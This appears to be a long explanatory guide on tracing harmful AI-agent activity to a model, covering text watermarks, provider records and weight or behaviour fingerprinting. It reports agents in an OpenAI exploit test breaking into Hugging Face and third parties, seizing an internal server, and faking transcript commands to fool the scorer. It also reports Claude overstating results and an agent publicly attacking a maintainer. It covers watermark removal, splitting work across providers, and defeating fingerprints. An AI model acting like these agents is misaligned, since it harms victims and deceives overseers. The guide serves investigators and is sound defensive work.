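Anthropic has published the most detail about its watermarks. It uses a version of SynthID-Text. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks as of early December 2026, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Text from the chat app, Claude Code and the API carries the watermark, as does text from Claude when customers use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The watermark may be unreliable for six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, if the operator changes the settings that control randomness.

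Whether a text has a watermark also depends on when it was written. Anthropic started with models launched on or after 2 August 2026 and gradually added older ones. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) records that Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 as unmarked on 23 September and as marked by 8 November. An email that a Sonnet 5 agent sent in early September would therefore probably have no watermark.

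Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. OpenAI built a text watermark but said in 2024 that it had not released it, partly because of wrongly flagged text and the burden on non-native speakers. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that OpenAI told ChatGPT users in August 2026 about plans to expand its own efforts. The agents' posts on the German wiki date from May to July, so they probably carry no watermark.

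Open-weight models are the largest gap in watermark coverage. The software that picks each token adds these watermarks, and an operator who runs a downloaded model controls that software and can leave the watermark out. This does not apply to a watermark that a developer has trained into the weights.

### Getting a sample checked

The provider holds the key, so an outsider normally has to ask the provider to run the detector. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. If an agent attacked a wholesaler's site, the wholesaler would probably have to go through the police or a researcher, because it is not on this list.

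Each provider has its own key, so a negative answer from Anthropic doesn't show whether Gemini wrote the text. The investigator has to ask every plausible provider separately. A provider may give only a verdict, since current public detectors calculate a score but don't release it. The investigator should ask for the score and the false-positive rate for texts of that length, because the verdict is hard to weigh against other evidence without them.

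Testing for a watermark without its key has had limited success. Desyatirikov asked Claude models to finish sentences with one of four fruits after a particular string of digits. If a model is watermarked, it should favour the same fruits after the same digits, however the sentence begins. Ten versions of this test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found a strong pattern, but Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

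Desyatirikov repeated the test on Sonnet 5 in November and found a similar pattern, where there had been almost none in September. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had also started marking, still showed nothing. These tests examine a live service, so they can't establish whether a ransom note someone has already received contains a watermark.

### Editing, paraphrase and translation

Light editing weakens a watermark but may not remove it. Suppose each green list depends on the four preceding tokens, and someone changes every tenth token of the 200-token text. Each change affects its own position and the next four, so half the tokens are now green only as often as chance predicts. The expected number of green tokens drops from 100 to 75, and *z* drops from 8.2 to about 4.1, just above the threshold. Changing every fifth token would affect every position, leaving no detectable watermark.

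Paraphrasing with a second model greatly reduces the watermark signal, and Nemecek and colleagues report that the signal does not survive translation. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) argue in *Watermarking* that no strong watermark can withstand an attacker who keeps adapting. An operator could therefore have an unmarked open-weight model rewrite everything the agent sends. Relying on an unproven ready-made tool is riskier. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a supposed removal tool had collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

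Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's translations also carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. A threat that a person wrote in Russian and translated with Claude could therefore test positive even if no agent was involved. An agent running on another model could also paste in a paragraph that Claude wrote for someone else, so investigators should remove quotations before testing.

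### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary and had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to make both visible and hidden disclosures, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

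| | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | EU code of practice | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | The same dates, with compatible watermark detectors due by 2 February 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Text | Covered, with exceptions | Watermark required from 200 tokens | No marking duty |
| Detection | Output must be detectable | Provider must offer a detector, free in principle | Provider must offer a free tool for images, video and audio |

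Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* notes that the Commission's guidelines exclude source code, very short outputs and communication between machines from the EU's marking requirement. Much of what an intruding agent produces falls into one of these categories, and notes that agents leave for one another on a wiki arguably would too. A provider can still mark more than the law requires, as Anthropic does by marking text at the model level.

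Under the code, regulators, police, journalists and researchers will get free access to detectors. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code restricts less reliable methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists rather than the public.

Another part of Article 50 may help to find the operator. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), providers must design agents to tell the people they deal with that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. A malicious operator will try to prevent this, but if an honest operator's agent causes damage by accident, it may have named the operator in an email.

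### Whether the mark has to name the model

EU law doesn't require the mark to name the model. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, quotes the code as requiring signed metadata to record whether AI generated or altered the content, while further details about the content's origin are optional. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone for text of that kind.

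California's law requires more, but only for images, video and audio. As passed in 2024, it requires the hidden disclosure to include the names of the provider and the AI system, and the system's version, as far as feasible. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that lawmakers are already considering changes to several of the law's requirements.

A text watermark still points to a provider, because detecting it requires that provider's key. The published version of SynthID-Text doesn't embed a message, so it can't identify the model version. Anthropic might be able to tell its models apart if each had its own key, but Desyatirikov found similar patterns in Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as one would expect if they share keys. If they do, a positive result shows that the text came from a Claude model, but not which one.

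Separate keys would also increase false alarms. If Anthropic gave each of its 19 listed models its own key, and the test for each key had a 1 percent false-positive rate, an unmarked text tested against all 19 keys would match at least one about 17 percent of the time. A stricter threshold would fix this but require longer texts.

Other watermarks can carry a short message, such as a model version or an account number. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user, organisation or conversation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify this claim, because a provider could secretly give each customer a different key.

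## Obtaining confirmation from the provider's records

Besides checking a text for a watermark, a company that hosts a model may be able to find a record of the request that produced the text, with the model ID, the account and the time. A match between an outsider's evidence and such a record is usually better evidence than any fingerprint. Outsiders can't search the records themselves, so they have to give the provider something specific to look for before it deletes the records, and then rely on its account of what it found.

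### What a provider can look up

A host's account records show who pays for an account, which access keys belong to it and which IP addresses have used those keys. Its request records show when each request arrived, which model answered and how many tokens it used. If the host also stores the content, it can search prompts, outputs, tool calls and their results.

A developer also has records of its own training and test runs. An investigator should ask for a search of these as well as of customer accounts, because a search of customer accounts alone would not find an agent that the company was running itself.

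| What the outsider supplies | What the provider can compare it with | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual string, such as a stolen credential or an invented file name | Prompts, outputs, tool calls and their results | Some agents may only have read the string |
| The exact times of a series of commands | The times of requests and tool calls | A script can keep sending commands after the model has stopped |
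| An access key from a piece of malware | Account records | The key may be stolen |
| A source address | The provider's own network, and the addresses that used each account | The address may belong to a relay |
| An email or post by the agent | Outputs | Someone may have edited it |

An unusual string works best for searching the host's records, and a decoy service can create one by giving every visitor a different fake key. The harness will normally pass that key to the host in its next request, so a single search can find the session.

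Times can also work if there are enough of them. Suppose that 100,000 agents are running on a host's service and that each makes a tool call every ten seconds. A victim who reports one command, timed to the second, has described about 10,000 of them. If the times are independent, each further command leaves about a tenth of the remaining agents, so after six commands the expected number of wrong agents that still fit is

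100,000 × (1/10)⁶ = 0.1

If network delays mean the victim can only narrow the time of each command to a five-second window, each command rules out half the remaining agents instead of nine-tenths, and it takes about 20 commands to get the same result.

### How long the records last and who can demand them

Hosts often delete the content of requests before other records. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI normally kept API prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Anthropic's policy that year allowed it to keep material flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, so an attack that set off a safeguard may stay on record longer. Some business customers have *zero-retention* contracts, under which the host does not store prompts and outputs after answering. The host still needs some usage records for billing, which may be enough to compare times but not to search for a string.

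Some incidents take much longer than 30 days to surface. Agents made their last edits to the German wiki on 2 July 2026, and researchers published their findings on 4 September. If an ordinary customer had run those agents under a 30-day limit, the host would have deleted the text by about 1 August. An investigator should therefore ask every plausible provider on the first day to preserve its records, without waiting to find out which of them was involved.

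Police can usually demand more than a victim can. In the United States, they can require a communications or cloud service to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they apply for a court order. OpenAI's policy has been to require a warrant before it discloses prompts and outputs. Forbes reported on one such US warrant in October 2025. The administrator of a child abuse site had told an undercover agent about two ChatGPT prompts, which gave investigators the wording they needed to ask OpenAI to identify the account that had sent them.

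A private victim can go to the police, ask the provider to search its records voluntarily, or sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the provider to name the account holder. A court can also stop a provider from deleting records, but it can't recover what the provider never stored. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts.

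### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the connection

A victim can have a great deal of evidence and still not know which model was involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack log of more than 17,000 events. The company thought the harness was probably built for security research, but it did not know the model. It mentioned two possibilities, a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. Neither fit, because the agents were running on two of OpenAI's own models during a test.

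OpenAI, by contrast, had records of the agents but didn't know they had attacked Hugging Face. The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decide that it need not stop |
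| 5 July | | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal package server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break in, and the company shuts them out | The tests continue |
| 16 July | The company discloses the intrusion | |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | A new alert leads staff to ExploitGym again, and they begin stopping the runs |
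| 20 July | Staff recognise credentials that OpenAI has found, and report two further matches | Staff find Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announces its role |

The agents had been storing files in someone's account at a third company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI's staff found the credentials there and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

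Matching credentials alone did not prove a connection, because the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on public web pages, where another intruder could have found them too. OpenAI says only that the match made a connection possible. But Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of OpenAI's internal package server and the same account at Organization 1. It would be very odd for an unrelated intruder to leave all three.

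An outside attacker who had broken into both companies could also have left the matching credentials, server name and storage account. OpenAI could check this against its transcripts, which recorded what each agent had reasoned and done during the test. Without the transcripts, the matches would have connected the two intrusions but not shown that a model at OpenAI had caused either.

According to the published accounts, no behavioural fingerprint contributed to this identification. On 16 July, Hugging Face still needed another company's records to compare with its own. If OpenAI had searched its test runs for Hugging Face's name when the two companies made contact on 17 July, it might have found the connection three days earlier.

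### Working out which model did what

Outsiders could not have told from the traces at Hugging Face which model did which part of the work. The agents shared techniques and stolen credentials, and an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied a method of running commands that agents on the research model had already used. A classifier would have had trouble telling the two models apart from those commands.

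OpenAI's description of the models changed as it learned more. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release". A week later, it said the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. In its August report, OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to that prototype, including the main chain of actions that led into Hugging Face's systems. It attributed a smaller part to the GPT-5.6 Sol agents, including creating a repository and reading limited private data.

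The alert on 19 July could easily have led investigators to name the wrong model. Some of the activity inside OpenAI that day came from a third model, another internal one, which OpenAI does not list among the models that attacked Hugging Face. Even with full access to the records, investigators have to connect a model to the particular actions that caused the harm, not just to the run that triggered the alert.

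To find the relevant runs, OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the location of the message board that the agents used. The search returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol accounts for about 10 percent of these transcripts, but only about 5 percent of the agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board used it without taking part in the attack.

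Any search for a string has the same problem. An agent that reads a stolen password on a message board has that password in its record, even if it never uses it. The provider has to check whether the string first appears in something the model wrote or in something it received.

### Shutting down the research model

OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family by 23 July and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of the models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more saved state from the same family, which it had missed because hardly anyone was using it. The company moved the saved states to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

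The order of these steps shows why even a model's developer may not be able to identify it by name alone. Several versions can exist at once, and one that nobody is monitoring can stay in use after the company thinks it has shut everything down.

The shutdown also made it harder to check OpenAI's account. Outsiders could no longer run the model to compare its behaviour with the evidence, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Keeping the weights encrypted could still allow a supervised test later.

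### What METR and Redwood Research could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI had first planned for two days. The three investigators accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

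They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and the more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

The first set of about 285 transcripts was too narrow for reliable conclusions, because OpenAI had chosen it by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied the larger set from the message-board search. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

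This is a good test, because if a company hands over only the convenient transcripts, some messages will have no known author. But it can't rule out a small contribution by another model. If a third model had written 1 percent of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. Wijk and colleagues also leave open whether other models played a small part.

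The records were not entirely reliable. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and some had learned to make a transcript show one command while another ran. At least 96 transcripts contained faked commands or results. The investigators found only small trials of this, and no sign that the agents were trying to deceive human readers. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it handed over, unless the monitors use different logs.

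Faked commands in a transcript don't change which model ran, but they can make a genuine match fail. If the transcript shows a harmless command in place of the one in the victim's log, a search for the logged command will miss the session. Investigators should therefore compare several kinds of evidence, including times and credentials.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they thought it tended to describe the agents too charitably. It was also one of the two models under investigation. They found no case of it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

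OpenAI's agreement with the investigators limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover the events in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

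The inquiry therefore strongly supports the claim that agents in OpenAI's test attacked Hugging Face. Its evidence for which model produced which transcript is less independent, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts already divided between the two models and the investigators could not run the research model to test the division.

### Why a provider may not give a full answer

A provider has a conflict of interest when asked to confirm its model's role, because it chooses which records to search and may face lawsuits, lose customers and trigger reporting deadlines if it confirms. The conflict is worst when the provider also operates the agent, because it then holds most of the evidence about its own conduct. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its agents' activity on the German wiki only after outsiders had written about it.

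In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI can reasonably point out in its defense that it announced its role the day after the companies matched their evidence, named one of the models, hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings, and gave outside researchers unusual access. It could add that publishing complete logs would expose stolen credentials and other people's private data, and that it might have blamed the wrong model if it had made an early announcement based on incomplete records.

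This reply is convincing about the main finding, since a company has little reason to invent its own responsibility for a break-in. It is less convincing about how far the incident went. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report left out the specific prompt it had given the agents. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, an arrangement that can let a company keep findings confidential.

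Statements about what a company has *not* found also deserve caution. On 28 July OpenAI described "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company had notified dozens of third parties by late September. The two statements don't contradict each other, because the later review was broader and included unwanted posts on websites, but someone who took the July statement as a final count would have been badly wrong. The company's September examples don't name the sites, so a website owner with strange traffic can't tell from them whether OpenAI's agents caused it.

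Identifying the model can even help a company avoid other questions. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour, instead of the environment and management's decisions, risk building the company's defence for it. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue supports their point, because the research model's name does not explain it. Nor does the name explain why the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports.

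Official investigators can demand records that a company would not volunteer. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Other investigators can still make a provider's answer easier to check:

- They can ask which systems and dates the provider searched, and which records it had already deleted. "We found no match" means little if the text was gone before the search.
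- They can keep back part of their evidence. If a victim supplies ten commands from its log and the provider replies with the next five, the provider almost certainly has the right session.
- They can ask for the model ID and settings from the original record, since the account may have switched models later.

Investigators can also check their findings against the victim's records. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (September 2026) describes an investigation that began when employees of a startup learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product. They found fragments of code that agents had left on a public link-shortening service. One fragment scanned Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's internal package server. The team reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and sent its findings to Hugging Face, which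 confirmed that they matched evidence from its own investigation.

Hugging Face had not known about this particular list of links, which had been public for more than two months. The team had Hugging Face's confirmation three days before it notified OpenAI. Confirming with the victim works only if the victim's evidence is independent of the provider's. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's later account of the intrusion, so agreement between that account and OpenAI's own is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be.

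### When the provider finds the misuse first

Sometimes the provider discovers the misuse before any victim contacts it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code in September 2025. The company investigated for about ten days, closed accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and had succeeded in a small number of cases.

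In this case the model was known from the start, because the investigation began in the host's own records. It was harder to identify the people behind the accounts and to work out what had happened at the targets. The transcripts alone were not enough to establish what had happened there. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results and claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so only a target's own logs can show whether a login succeeded.

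Such reports are useful because they reveal attacks that the victims may not have noticed, but outsiders can rarely check them. Security researchers criticised Anthropic's report for not including technical details, such as internet addresses, that other organisations could search for in their logs. Providers also publish only the cases they notice and choose to describe, so their reports can't show how often criminals use one company's model compared with another's.

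### Agents that no provider can see in full

A developer has no log to search when someone runs its open weights on private hardware. Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 this way to analyse the attack, after hosted models' safeguards had blocked requests containing real attack commands.

If an intruder does the same, investigators have to look for other companies' records. If the operator rented the hardware, a cloud company may have records of who paid for it and when it ran. Those records can lead investigators to the operator and to a disk containing the weights, but the cloud company may not know which model its customer ran.

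An operator can also divide an agent's work among several providers. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's anonymous operator later told Shambaugh that the agent ran in the OpenClaw harness on a virtual machine and switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

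A provider may see only part of an agent's activity, even if nobody hides anything from it. One company may receive only the requests about code, and another only those about the blog. Each set may look harmless by itself, and a company that searches its records for the rejected code change may truthfully report that its model did not write the post.

Asking every provider to search its records for the post's text could narrow the list of candidates, but more than one provider might find it. When a harness switches models mid-conversation, it may send the earlier text to the new model as context. The post would then appear in the first provider's outputs and in the second provider's prompts. An investigator who asks only whether a provider's records contain the text could blame the model that read the post instead of the one that wrote it. The harness's log, if the operator kept one, may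 be the only record of the whole sequence.

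## Tracing an altered or copied model to its origin

Suppose police seize the machine behind an intrusion and find a large file of weights called "final-v7". No provider has records of what the model did, and nobody recognises the name. It is probably an altered version of a published model, because training a capable model from scratch costs far more than changing an existing one. Investigators need to know its *lineage*, the chain of models it was fine-tuned, merged or distilled from, because it may have inherited their flaws and abilities.

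### How one model descends from another

| Change | What somebody does | What tends to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on new examples | The layout of the weights and many habits in answering |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them | Part of each parent's weights and habits |
| Pruning | Removes weights or whole layers to make the model smaller | The remaining weights, though retraining may change them |
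| Quantisation | Stores each weight with fewer bits | Nearly all behaviour, but not the file's hash |
| Distillation | Trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" | Some of the teacher's skills and phrasing, but none of its weights |

People often make several of these changes in sequence. Somebody might fine-tune two copies of a model, merge them and quantise the result to fit on a laptop. A distilled model usually has two ancestors, because the student often starts as a copy of a published model other than the teacher and is then trained on the teacher's outputs. Most lineage tests find only the model that supplied the starting weights.

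### Comparing the weights

Police who have the model file can compare it directly with published models. A hash matches only an exact copy, so they need a measure of similarity to trace an altered one.

One such measure relies on the order of a network's internal units. Each layer has thousands of these units, and shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Their order depends on random numbers drawn before training, so unit 17 in one developer's model has nothing to do with unit 17 in another's. Fine-tuning doesn't change this order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units sit in the same positions. If a layer had only ten units, those of two unrelated models would line up perfectly by chance about once in 3.6 million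 tries.

The test produces a *p-value*, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models were unrelated. Among 21 models built like Meta's Llama 2, it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

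A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues built another version that realigns the units before comparing them. It doesn't give exact p-values, but it separated related from unrelated models even after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch. It also works on models of different shapes, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

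Investigators can also compare the two models' internal activity as they process the same text. *AttnDiff* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence each new one. Its similarity scores stayed at 0.9879 or higher for pruned models, while heavy pruning caused some weight-based fingerprints to fail.

Models can also resemble each other because the same company trained them in the same way, even if neither descends from the other. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes between independent models, models of different sizes from one series, and models that share a base. For each type of weight, the method squares the weights in a layer, adds them up and takes the square root, which gives one number per layer. These numbers form a profile of each model, and the method correlates the profiles of the two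 models. On more than 110 pairs, this separated the three cases much better than earlier methods, which mostly recognised only a shared base.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) used the spread of the weights in each layer to argue that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that it had built the model by further training another company's model. When Chen and colleagues tested a similar measure, it gave high scores to models with a shared base, but its scores for independent models overlapped with its scores for models from the same series. A high score on such a measure is therefore a good reason to run a test like the one by Zhu and colleagues, but it is not enough to support a public accusation.

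### Comparing answers when the weights are out of reach

If the suspect model is available only as a service, investigators can test whether it agrees with a possible parent more often than unrelated models do. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. The investigator sends the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and several *control* models that are known not to be its ancestors. The prompts avoid openings like "To be or not to", which every model would continue in the same way.

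2. The investigator compares only the first token of each reply. The share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with the possible parent is μ, and the share on which it agrees with control number *i* is μᵢ.

3. For each control, a z-test checks whether μ is larger than μᵢ by more than chance would explain. With *T* prompts, and with *p* as the average of the two shares, the usual formula is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

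4. The method reports a derivation only if μ beats every control. It adjusts the thresholds for the number of controls, to keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5 percent.

Suppose the suspect's output matches the possible parent's on 420 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control's on 350. Then *z* is about 3.2, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 1,500 tests. With ten controls, the strictest threshold is one in 200, so the result passes.

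The 5 percent accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Two independently trained medical models may also agree unusually often because their developers used similar textbooks. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that some independently trained models behaved more alike than some models and their real derivatives.

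The method's record on real models is therefore more informative than its nominal error rate. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, none larger than 4 billion weights, 90 to 95 percent of the derivations it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of those that existed. On the more varied collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derivations found from 56 to 77 percent but lowered the share of correct reports from 95 to 92 percent, because the test began to pick up faint resemblances between unrelated models. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10 percent of its reports on that collection were correct. An investigator testing a coding model should therefore include other coding models among the controls.

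### Shared mistakes and rare prompts

Many random prompts get the same answer from most models, so they do little to identify a suspect model's parent. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) instead checks whether the suspect repeats a possible parent's mistakes. (Krishna and Jain's STEMMA, which measured how often models claim a false identity, is a different work.) The method picks 40 multiple-choice questions that the possible parent answers wrongly, confidently and consistently, and that an unrelated model seldom gets wrong in the same way. It puts each question to the suspect four times, with the options in a different order each time. The score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the parent's mistake.

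The test covered 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. With the cut-off set so that no more than 1 percent of unrelated pairs matched (at most six of 672), the method found 86 of the 98 related pairs, or 87.8 percent. The best of four earlier methods found 19.4 percent, partly because many of the suspect models ran with chat formatting that their parent models lacked. System prompts, role-play and document search reduced the new method's accuracy only slightly, and it found 93.5 percent in a separate test with such changes.

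The chance of a false match grows with the number of possible parents an investigator tests, as it does with the number of watermark keys. If each test has a 1 percent false match rate and the errors are independent, an unrelated model would match at least one of 50 candidates about 39 percent of the time. The method also requires the possible parent's score for each answer option, so the parent must be open or its developer must help. Someone who expects the test could also retrain the suspect model to answer this type of question differently.

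*RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) fingerprints a model by its replies to nonsense strings that mix several alphabets. People fine-tune models on ordinary language, so fine-tuning should change these replies very little. A search program adjusts a string until the original model reliably gives one particular reply, and checks that some altered copies give it too. The developer doesn't have to change the model.

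After the researchers fine-tuned four models on five datasets, 93 to 100 percent of these fingerprints still worked. Results varied much more across nine derivatives of Llama 2 7B that other people had published. All ten fingerprints worked on a Japanese derivative, but only two worked on Meditron, a medical model. None of the ten worked on any of five unrelated models. The researchers count any match as an identification, but Meditron's two matches are weaker evidence than that rule implies. Those fifty failures are still compatible with a false-match rate of about 6 percent per prompt. At that rate, an unrelated model would match two or more of ten prompts about 12 percent of the time.

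The nonsense prompts are also easy to block. A filter that rejected unusually improbable text stopped all of them. More natural prompts got through 80 to 90 percent of the time, but only 60 to 80 percent of the fingerprints that used them survived fine-tuning.

A developer that has kept its training records can use the order in which its model saw the training text to check whether a suspect model derives from it. Models remember recent examples slightly better than old ones, so Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to text that came later in the developer's training run. If the developer shuffled the text at random, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance. The developer can therefore calculate the test's false-positive rate exactly, however similar the two models' training data may be.

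The correlation is tiny, often below 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. It still gave p-values of 1 in 100 million or smaller for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. The test also uncovered a mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use. The name says that the model's training text had no duplicates, but the test strongly suggests that its developer trained it on the version with duplicates.

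A variant of this test needs only text the suspect model has written, such as posts on a wiki. The developer repeats the last part of the original model's training several times, with the data in a different order each time, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. With 640 tokens from the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an open model, the typical p-value was about 0.001, though in a quarter of the trials it was 0.06 or higher. In smaller experiments, the test stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1 percent as many documents as the model had originally trained on.

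### Secret questions trained into the weights

Before releasing a model, a developer can also train it to give unusual replies to secret questions, then put those questions to any service it suspects of copying the model. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes placing 1,024 such question-and-reply pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. The replies have to be unlikely enough that other models won't give them by accident. Training on very strange replies damages the model, though, so the method picks words just outside the most likely ones.

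Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, instead hide a message in ordinary questions that have two acceptable answers. Their method, SimPrint, works like this:

- **Planting the message.** An eight-byte name is turned into 24 bytes by an error-correcting code, which adds spare information so that the name remains readable if some of it is damaged. The 24 bytes contain 192 bits, with one question for each bit. The developer edits the model to change its answer to about half the questions and leaves the rest alone.

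- **Registering it.** Before release, the developer deposits a hash of the name and the secret answer key with a timestamping service. Without this step, anyone could question a stranger's model and then invent an answer key that spells out their own name.

- **Checking a suspect.** The developer asks all 192 questions, turns the answers back into bits and tries to recover the name. Refusals and unclear answers count as missing.

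The code can repair up to eight wrong bytes out of 24. A single wrong answer makes a whole byte wrong, so if 5 percent of the answers change at random, about eight bytes will be wrong, which is the limit.

Hong and colleagues compared SimPrint with older schemes. The results for Llama3-8B include these success rates:

| Change to the model | Instructional Fingerprinting | Scalable Fingerprinting | SimPrint |
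|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 70–80% | 81–84% | 100% |
| Merging | 0–100% | 0% | 100% |
| Pruning | 0% | 87–88% | 100% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Whether a fingerprint survives fine-tuning also depends on the model. On Qwen3-8B, Instructional Fingerprinting scored 100 percent before fine-tuning and zero after each of the three rounds. SimPrint scored 100 percent throughout on all three models tested.

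However, these are ordinary alterations, and a thief may deliberately try to remove the fingerprint. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that completely defeated ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. SimPrint came out a year later, and outsiders have not yet tested it in a comparable way. A recovered name is strong evidence of copying if the developer registered it in time, but a failed check is only weak evidence of innocence when the suspect had a reason to remove the fingerprint.

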